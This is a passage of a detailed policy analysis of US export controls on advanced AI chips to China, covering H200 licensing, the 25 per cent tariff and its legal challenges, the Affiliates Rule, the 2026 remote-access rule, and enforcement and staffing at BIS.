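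| Beijing was reportedly willing to admit | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Several large Chinese internet companies each received | About 10,000 |

The first two rows cover both Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and the others cover only the H200. BIS may not have refused all the rest of the 3.4 million, since some applications could still have been pending.

By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By late August Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China but still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026).

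Beijing was now a large part of the obstacle to sales, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology even though they were short of computing power. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should favour Chinese processors for running them. By August, the Chinese government was issuing import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

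Shipping chips to Hong Kong may satisfy both governments' rules. Hong Kong is outside the mainland, as Beijing required, but American export law treats it as part of China, so chips sent there can get the easier review. Two unnamed people interviewed by Reuters estimated that 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

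That estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000 or less. Sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or roughly $100,000 a chip. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate was too high.

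Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, and Nvidia still had its licences.

The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. AsiaOne valued those orders at more than $35 billion at list prices, over 14 times Nvidia's licensed sales in the October quarter.

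### How the government collects 25 per cent

President Trump imposed the payment in Proclamation 11,002, the day before the January rule, as a 25 per cent import tariff on the same class of advanced chips. The rule itself does not mention a payment. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a President "adjust the imports" of goods that Commerce finds threaten national security.

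The tariff can be charged because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and the chip has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China. The importer pays the tariff on entry. On a chip with a declared value of $30,000, the charge would be $7,500.

The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, public agencies, and most consumer and industrial uses. The Commerce Secretary can add more exemptions. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether the tariff applies to any chips other than those passing through the United States on their way abroad.

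The tariff was much more secure for the government than the August arrangement, which relied on an understanding with two companies, because a tariff has a published legal basis and a collection system. If the declared import value matched the sale price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would have raised about $600 million.

### Three legal doubts

Congress's researchers still found the charge legally debatable, because it looks like a price for an export licence. They set out objections based on Section 232, ECRA and the Constitution.

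The objection under Section 232 is that the tariff does not really adjust imports. Commerce's investigation had found that the United States made too few chips and depended on foreign suppliers. A tariff on chips that enter the country only for a government-required test does little about that problem, and it exempts most, perhaps all, of the chips that stay. The timing is also awkward, because the administration had announced the first version of the deal four months before Commerce completed its report.

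The government's best answer comes from the Supreme Court. In 1976 the Court held that the power to adjust imports includes charging licence fees. In *Learning Resources*, its 2026 decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs, it said that Section 232 authorises duties, unlike the emergency law. The government could add that a company can avoid the tariff by making its chips in the United States, which the investigation was meant to encourage. An American-made H200 could go to China tariff-free.

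ECRA poses a more specific problem because it forbids any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. No court appears to have interpreted that phrase. Opponents can argue that it covers a charge under another statute if the charge is the price of the licence, and that President Trump and BIS plainly designed the tariff and the rule to work together. The government can reply that the tariff applies to importing a chip, whatever BIS decides about exporting it. The tariff and the rule also need not cover the same chips, since importers might owe the tariff on some chips for domestic use, while no tariff would apply to American-made chips for China.

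This reply depends on the tariff. The 15 per cent arrangement of August 2025 was not based on an import duty, so the government would have found it harder to argue that a share of revenue from licensed sales was not a fee connected with the licences.

The constitutional objection is the most serious, because Congress could not fix it by passing a statute. The Export Clause bars taxes and duties on goods exported from any state to a foreign country. The Supreme Court has also applied it to taxes on bills of lading, the shipping documents that accompany exported goods, and on marine insurance for export shipments. The clause allows a general tax that also falls on exporters, but not a tax on goods because someone intends to export them.

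The government can argue that it collects the charge when chips arrive in the United States, and that the charge applies to a category that in principle includes chips for domestic use. Opponents would answer that the chips enter the country only on their way to China, and only because BIS requires it. The government could also try to defend the charge as a "user fee" for a service such as the security review, though it does not seem to have done so. Courts expect such a fee to match the service provided, but this one depends on the value of the chips.

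Most of the government's answers depend on some difference between the chips charged the tariff and the chips that go to China. If customs records showed that almost every chip charged the tariff then went to China, the government's position would weaken under both statutes and the Constitution.

### Who could sue?

A challenger needs standing, which means showing a court that the measure has harmed it directly. The companies that pay the tariff have the clearest injury but little reason to complain. If they won, BIS could simply refuse the licences, and they would lose sales worth far more than the tariff cost them. (Nvidia has less to lose now that it has stopped shipping, although it still needs BIS's approval for sales to other countries.)

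Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, claiming that ECRA bars the government from requiring such payments. They asked only to see company records and did not sue the government, so the arrangement will stand even if they win.

An importer that wanted to challenge the tariff would probably sue in the specialised court that hears tariff disputes. It might avoid much of the trouble that Changji, the Xinjiang textile company, had in challenging its listing, because the tariff rests on a law other than ECRA. But if no one sues, the legal questions may never reach a judge. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress's response may then decide, in practice, whether the executive can make deals like this one. Congress already had bills before it to restrict the sales.

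### The Affiliates Rule

The administration also bargained with export controls without asking for money. On 29 September 2025 BIS brought into force the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations.

Previously, the restrictions applied to a listed organisation but not automatically to its separately incorporated subsidiaries. If a listed Chinese electronics company owned 60 per cent of a parts maker, an American supplier could sell the parts maker goods without a licence, even if selling them to the parent required one because of its listing. The Affiliates Rule required a licence to sell those goods to either company, and suppliers had to find out who owned their customers.

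The change mattered more for the many goods below the chip thresholds, such as ordinary components, tools and less powerful graphics cards, than for the most powerful AI chips. Sellers already needed a licence to supply those chips to any company with a Chinese parent.

The Affiliates Rule was in effect for six weeks. President Trump met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, while China paused some of its restrictions on rare earths. BIS left the rule's text in the regulations, so it could restore the rule without rewriting it.

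The stay of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. That day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason and did not mention China. It said it had not considered the public comments on the rule and would leave them for later rules.

China was more open about the exchange. On the same day, its commerce ministry extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who linked the decision to the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reported a matching extension for companies on another Chinese blacklist and dated the talks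 to 20–23 September. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated BIS's extension as part of the truce.

BIS had justified the Affiliates Rule by the danger of listed companies buying through their subsidiaries, and that danger did not change between September and November 2025. A defender of these trades could say that ECRA serves foreign policy as well as national security, and that access to rare earths matters for both. A control that the government will never relax also gives the other side no reason to make concessions. But suppliers now have to plan around the negotiations. An American company whose Chinese customer is half-owned by a listed firm can sell to it freely until 10 January, but does not know whether it will need a licence the next day.

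## Can chip controls reach computing power rented abroad?

Until November 2026, BIS controlled the sale and movement of advanced chips but not their rental. A Shanghai developer that could not buy H100s, even through a subsidiary in Malaysia, could rent them from a Malaysian company. The chips stayed in the data centre while the developer uploaded its program and data and downloaded the trained model.

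This gap was much older than the chip rules. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer of such a service receives the results of a calculation but never the machine, so there was no export of goods to license. After October 2022, this position let Chinese companies rent access to chips that BIS barred them from owning. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties.

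The deals later became much larger. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). In December 2025 a Japanese cloud company agreed to rent Tencent 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, for $1.2 billion. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would take about three months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a controlled model. Such rentals were legal, even when the data centre was in the United States.

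### Earlier attempts

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider could normally have kept serving a Chinese customer after reporting it. The proposal covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. BIS had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions on his first day.

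The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power some buyers could rent out, but Commerce dropped it in May 2025, before anyone had to comply. The same day, BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew a foreign cloud company would use its chips to train models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rentals remained legal.

Tan notes that BIS could also have attached conditions on remote use to its export licences, and suggests that it didn't because it did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. But sellers didn't need a licence to ship chips to much of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia and Indonesia, so BIS had nothing to attach a condition to there. When it began licensing H200s for China in January 2026, it did restrict who could use them remotely. The House of Representatives passed bills on remote access in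 2024 and 2026, but neither had become law when BIS acted.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

In October 2025 The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports a suspicion that it sold remote access to Chinese companies. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have broken the existing rules, but renting them to an ordinary Chinese company generally would not have.

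In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud customers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Days later, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board was investigating. BIS released its rule on remote access the following Monday, 16 November.

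The scandal probably influenced the rule's timing more than its content. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but Wiley describes it as "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster says that industry had generally expected parts of it.

Specialists were surprised when BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Who wrote the rule probably doesn't affect its validity, since BIS issued it under its own powers. But companies have to send their comments to an agency that says it did not write the text.

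### What section 744.24 requires

The main control is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a company to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the company knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. It does not require a licence for the rental itself. The section also covers servers and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

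Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of the chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit equals about 333 B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be almost seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 would be 45 times.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long the customer rents the chips. Renting 10,000 H100s for a week would exceed it, but renting 700 for several years would not. A customer just below the limit would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which rules out training the largest models but not smaller ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported using 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, and 758 of those chips could supply that in about five months.

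An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company might stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, though it would struggle to train one large model that way.

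Whether the supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows when it ships the chips. Under the Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores the evidence. BIS also expects exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

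The control continues to apply after delivery. Suppose a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s to serve local hospitals and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a developer in Beijing. The chips stay in Thailand, but the EAR treat a change of end use within one foreign country as an in-country transfer, so the Thai company needs a licence. If it had sold the data centre first, the new owner would need the licence, even though it had no part in the original purchase. A later seller also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content.

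BIS will review applications case by case. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary faces a presumption of denial if it tries to buy the same chips, so the rules are still less strict for renting than for buying.

An exception covers commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exception could be valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose apps depend on recommendations. But the GPUs that run these systems can also train language models, and the data centre's owner may not know which of the two a customer is doing.

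### Five more countries

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as BIS gets monthly reports.

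That exclusion does not apply to section 744.24. An American cloud company can freely bring chips into Malaysia to serve Malaysian customers, but it needs a licence to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer. The table assumes that none of the customers is on the Entity List or has military connections.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys 500 H100s for local customers | No licence | Licence |
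| An American cloud company installs 5,000 H100s in Malaysia for local customers | No licence | No licence, with monthly reports |
| The American company rents 1,000 of those H100s to a Shanghai developer | No licence | Licence |
| A Japanese company buys 15,000 B200s to rent to Tencent | No licence | Licence |
| A Texas data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai developer | No licence | No licence |

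BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. It said it would consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status for their countries in the US export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List.

A separate part of the rule tightens the foundry controls of January 2025, under which a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted. BIS removed some ways to overcome that presumption for chips whose designers it has not approved or authorised and are in countries to which AI chip exports require a licence. For example, a little-known designer in Singapore now has fewer ways to show that its video chip should not be restricted. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries, much as it wanted oversight of those that use data centres there.

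### Goods or services?

Under the rule, BIS still licenses the movement or transfer of a chip, but now considers who will use the chip remotely. This is narrower than treating remote access as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rule. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the exemption for cloud services but does not, on its face, entirely overturn BIS's 2009 position.

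This drafting gives BIS a reasonable legal defence. ECRA covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and it directs Commerce to restrict end uses that threaten national security. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the one on sales to Chinese-owned companies. A challenger would probably have to find a clear prohibition in ECRA, which is the test from *Changji*, the Entity List case. The statute contains no obvious ban on considering a data centre's customers.

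The weakest application is to the Thai company in the example above. The company still owns the chips, has not moved them, and is using them for the same kind of work for a different customer. If that counts as a new end use, BIS can regulate a foreign company's choice of customers for as long as it owns the chips. Opponents could also cite the bills in Congress as evidence that ECRA did not already cover cloud services. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, says that existing controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing power and that legislation would secure BIS's authority. But Congress may also pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has, so the bills don't settle the question.

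Chips in a Texas data centre are never exported, so section 744.24 does not apply if the owner rents them to a Shanghai developer. In May, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones. He thought they had so far preferred data centres in other countries because the US government can more easily collect intelligence at home. Chinese companies may now accept that risk.

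### Contracts signed before the rule

Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies with more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on the way on 19 November have a separate grace period, which ends on 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

BIS seems to have chosen the threat of future restrictions carefully. A data centre that continues an old contract may not be exporting or transferring anything, so BIS might find it hard to prove a violation, but it can still refuse the company its next generation of chips. Tan says many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved computing power for five to seven years, so an operator without a licence may have to break a contract that was legal when signed.

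BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". They matter because a company that supplied chips years ago could face penalties if the sale was illegal at the time. BIS might be able to show that a sale was illegal if the seller knew about a military customer. For an ordinary commercial rental, it would have to explain why companies should not have relied on its opinions of 2009 and 2014.

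### Can BIS check who is using the chips?

A BIS inspector can count the servers in a data centre but can't see who is using them over the internet. According to Tan, a customer can hide by renting through a shell company with anonymous owners, disguising its location with a virtual private network, or dividing a large training run among several clusters so that no operator sees the total. He also cites GAO's findings that BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware.

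Cloud companies could monitor more of what happens on their machines, but they generally say they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy. Most of the checking will therefore fall to them and to chip sellers. They may get little help from the Commerce Department. A week before BIS released the rule, Powers (2026) wrote in *Mind the Gap* (CSIS) that the department was emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

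In an earlier CSIS article, *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, Reinsch and Putnam thought the most practical way to cover cloud services was to control the end user, because BIS already had a system for doing so. They worried about any approach that relied on cloud providers' judgement and users' honesty about their intentions. Section 744.24 mostly follows their advice, since it depends on where the customer's parent company is based. Their reasoning suggests that this test will be easier to enforce than the recommender exception, which has the weakness they identified because it depends on what the customer is really doing.

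BIS has one strong advantage in that data centre operators need new chips every few years and most want Nvidia's. Nvidia can refuse to supply a customer it distrusts without having to prove anything in court. Nvidia's reported revenue condition was a crude way to screen customers, and it would not ensure compliance with the new rule, because a large cloud company could earn 60 per cent of its revenue outside China and still rent Chinese customers many times the permitted computing power.

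John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, did not share those reservations about the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said it would close loopholes China had used "for years" and help protect America's lead in AI. He added that the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That was true of Blackwell chips, but BIS had already approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of less advanced chips to China.

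Tan argued against acting too early, saying that the United States could use this leverage only once and that China might retaliate or develop its own chips faster. Data centres in Southeast Asia might also turn to Chinese suppliers to avoid American paperwork. That seems unlikely in the near term, because Chinese chipmakers have few AI chips to export. Case-by-case review also lets BIS keep some of its bargaining power, since it can still offer licences to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

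The rule may already have had a commercial effect. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled in roughly the first two weeks. SemiAnalysis also thought that Chinese developers might train their models at home and run them abroad. This would fit the threshold, because training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips, while a company can serve a finished model from many small, separate sites, each with fewer than 758 H100s.

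## How fast do the controls change, and what does that cost?

BIS has tended to take a long time to decide on a control but to act quickly once it has decided. It asked cloud providers about the remote access gap on 17 October 2023, but didn't put its rule on remote access on public display until 16 November 2026, more than three years later. The rule took effect three days after that.

The table counts the days from each announcement to the date when companies had to comply or could benefit.

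| Announced | Action | Instrument | Effect | Days to effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022 | First chip rule | Rule | Tighter | 14 | Revised after 375 days |
| 17 Oct 2023 | Revised thresholds | Rule | Tighter | 31 | Corrected after 170 days |
| 23 Oct 2023 | Early start for some Nvidia chips | Notice to Nvidia | Tighter | 0 | Rule took over after 25 days |
| 2 Dec 2024 | Memory control | Rule | Tighter | 0 | Still in force |
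| 13 Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Rule | Tighter | 122 (planned) | Dropped after 120 days |
| 16 Jan 2025 | Foundry rule | Rule | Tighter | 15 | Tightened after 672 days |
| 9 Apr 2025 | H20 licence requirement | Letter | Tighter | 0 | Eased after about 3 months |
| 13 May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule not enforced | Press release | Looser | 0 | Formal repeal after 555 days |
| July 2025 | H20 licences promised | Assurance to Nvidia | Looser | About 30 | H200 decision about 5 months later |
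| 29 Sept 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Rule | Tighter | 0 | Suspended after 42 days |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended | Trade deal, then rule | Looser | 11 | Extended after 364 days in force |
| Dec 2025 | H200 sales to China | Presidential announcement, then rule | Looser | About 35 | Still in force |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Suspension extended | Rule | Looser | 0 | Due to end after 62 days |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Remote-access rule | Rule | Tighter | 3 | In force |

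Letters to companies and the press release took effect immediately. Most published rules took effect within about a month. Only the AI Diffusion Rule gave companies several months to comply, and the government abandoned it before that period ended.

The median wait was 3 days for the nine measures that tightened the controls and about 11 days for the five that loosened them, although these are small numbers. The two groups differed more in how long they lasted. BIS issued four tightening measures between January and September 2025, and the government dropped, eased or suspended three of them within four months. By early December 2026 it had not withdrawn any of the five loosening measures, although the November rule brought back a licence requirement for five of the countries that had benefited when Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

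A few parts of the AI Diffusion Rule also survived its repeal. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

BIS did not need public comments or new powers for any of these measures, so legal procedure cannot explain why some took much longer to prepare than others. It wrote the Affiliates suspension within 11 days of the Trump–Xi meeting and the H200 rule within about five weeks of the President's announcement, but took 555 days to delete a rule it had already disowned. BIS seems to move fastest when it is carrying out a specific presidential promise, while a difficult technical problem such as cloud access can wait for years.

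Some large changes never appeared as rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 states that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences to supply companies on the Entity List, mostly Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16. Even allowing for the different lengths of the two periods, this is a severe tightening, and a company reading only the regulations would have missed it.

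BIS has been making fewer changes. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the bureau as relatively inactive for most of the first 18 months of President Trump's second term. BIS added 142 names to the Entity List in 2025, compared with 465 in 2023, and none in the first half of 2026. The slowdown matters because a listed company can set up a new front company in much less than six months.

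### How much can BIS handle?

Export Administration, an office in BIS, both writes the rules and reviews licence applications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the office had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although BIS had meanwhile taken over control of many firearms exports from the State Department and imposed sweeping controls on Russia and China. The bureau as a whole grew from 403 positions to 585, but more than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan for the whole bureau since 2016.

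By January 2026, BIS was a "500-person agency" that had lost a series of longtime officials, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026). The administration wants to expand the agency, according to Torres Trade Law and testimony by BIS's head in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026).

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
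| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 25 | 65 |

BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A Senate Appropriations Committee bill would give BIS $414.2 million for 2027, most of what it asked for (*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

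The request would add 370 positions to enforcement but only 38 to Export Administration, so it would do more to catch violators than to shorten the wait for licences or clearer rules.

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, roughly 20 per cent fewer than in 2023, and took 62 days on average, up from 38 days in 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren made that comparison in a July letter criticising the Trump administration for the delays (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). But BIS puts the 2024 average at 60 days, so nearly all of the slowdown happened before President Trump returned to office. BIS also notes that a 43-day government shutdown interrupted its work in 2025.

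The average probably understates the delays, because it includes only applications that BIS has finished processing. Two surveys give an idea of the applications still waiting. In one by the research institute CSIS, 58 per cent of companies reported reviews averaging more than 180 days and 31 per cent more than 300, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* drew heavily on semiconductor exporters, so its results reflect chip exports better than exports in general.

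The other survey comes from the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents had waited at least three months for a pending licence, and 31 per cent had waited one to two years. The law gives BIS 90 days to resolve an application or refer it upwards.

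Even licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). Yet BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China in about six months, reportedly after Kessler pressed staff to hurry. Applications that the leadership cares about can evidently move much faster than others.

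### Who has BIS punished?

BIS reported $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. A few big cases account for much of the rise. Of the $108 million in civil penalties, $95 million came from one company, Cadence.

| Case | What the company or defendants allegedly did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems, July 2025 | Sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university under another name | Guilty plea; $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures |
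| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Sent chipmaking equipment through South Korea to a company on the Entity List | $252 million, the legal maximum |
| Super Micro servers, March 2026 | Conspired to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia | Three people indicted, including a Super Micro co-founder |
| Bosch, June 2026 | Supplied Huawei with German-made sensors and software covered by a foreign direct product rule | $36 million |

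None of the three companies that paid was selling AI chips. The table's only case about AI servers is the Super Micro indictment, and the government has yet to prove those charges. So BIS has a strong recent record of punishing large, identifiable companies, but that record is weaker evidence that it can stop smugglers who buy finished servers through shell companies.

BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal 2025, covering all kinds of goods in 73 countries. It did only 54 before shipment. Officers at embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 135 each if there were 12 officers all year. Kessler told Congress that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin".

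CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports a more serious complaint from some former Commerce officials, who allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. One disputed inquiry concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), unnamed officials told The New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted Commerce's investigators in August 2025 and said that Kessler had given permission. The case later moved to the Justice Department, which had requested it. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges are public.

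### What does sudden change cost?

Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip it had designed to meet BIS's published thresholds, is the clearest example of what a sudden change can cost. A company can protect itself by building less stock or designing chips further below the thresholds, but both reduce sales that BIS had decided to allow.

Business groups report wider losses, though the evidence is thin. Zheng writes that 36 per cent of companies in one survey had lost at least tens of millions of dollars to delayed licences and that 73 per cent had lost sales to Chinese competitors. Only 31 companies answered the survey, and the percentages on losses are all multiples of one eleventh, so they may describe as few as 11 companies. The respondents had an interest in faster licences, and some were healthcare or energy companies.

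Governments and data-centre developers have to plan much further ahead than BIS does. At the start of 2025, for example, Malaysian companies could generally buy advanced chips without an American licence. The AI Diffusion Rule then put the country under a national cap, which Commerce dropped before anyone had to comply. In November 2026 BIS required licences for Malaysian buyers, with three days' notice. A developer that began planning a large data centre in 2024 could have faced each of these policies before the centre opened.

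The Affiliates Rule caused a different kind of uncertainty because its suspension was due to end automatically on 10 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Suppliers had to prepare for the rule's return, which BIS postponed only the day before. In Zheng's survey, 85 per cent of companies expected a severe or moderate impact if the rule came back. Yet BIS estimated that suspending it would reduce licence applications by only 245 over the year, less than 1 per cent of the usual total. Both could be right if the main burden is investigating who owns each customer, or if suppliers would stop selling to doubtful customers rather than apply for licences.

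Long notice gives buyers time to stock up, as BIS argued in defence of its quick start in 2022. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule gives subsidiaries of listed companies 14 months to buy goods that BIS considers risky for them to have. BIS can give advance notice more safely when buyers cannot easily stockpile what they need. In September 2025, for example, it announced that three foreign-owned chip factories in China would lose their exemption from licensing at the end of the year. The factories could store some spare parts, but they could not stock up on years of future servicing and upgrades.

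Frequent reversals also make it less worthwhile to comply early. Companies that prepared for the AI Diffusion Rule wasted most of the money they spent, which they could have avoided by waiting. Learning a new rule can be expensive. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS said that Bosch's small American export-control team had lacked the expertise and resources to deal with a foreign direct product rule introduced in 2020. BIS penalized Bosch six years after the rule was introduced. Because BIS can still punish a violation after the control has ended, a company has less to gain from ignoring a control it expects to disappear.

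### Is it good that the controls are easy to reverse?

Reversible controls are easiest to defend when the technology changes quickly or BIS makes a mistake. After Nvidia designed chips around the first thresholds, BIS revised the thresholds about a year after issuing them, without waiting for a vote in Congress. When BIS accidentally removed controls on some high-performance computers in 2023, it restored them within months. If the new administration was right that the AI Diffusion Rule would alienate allies, it was better to stop the rule before companies rearranged their data centres. A control that the President can lift is also useful in negotiations, as China's concessions on rare earths suggest.

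But the same powers also allow reversals that have nothing to do with new evidence. Before 2025, BIS mostly changed the rules in response to new information about chips or buyers, such as Nvidia's slower links. Since then, it has suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal, and the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Miller & Chevalier observes that the government has increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool instead of mainly for national security.

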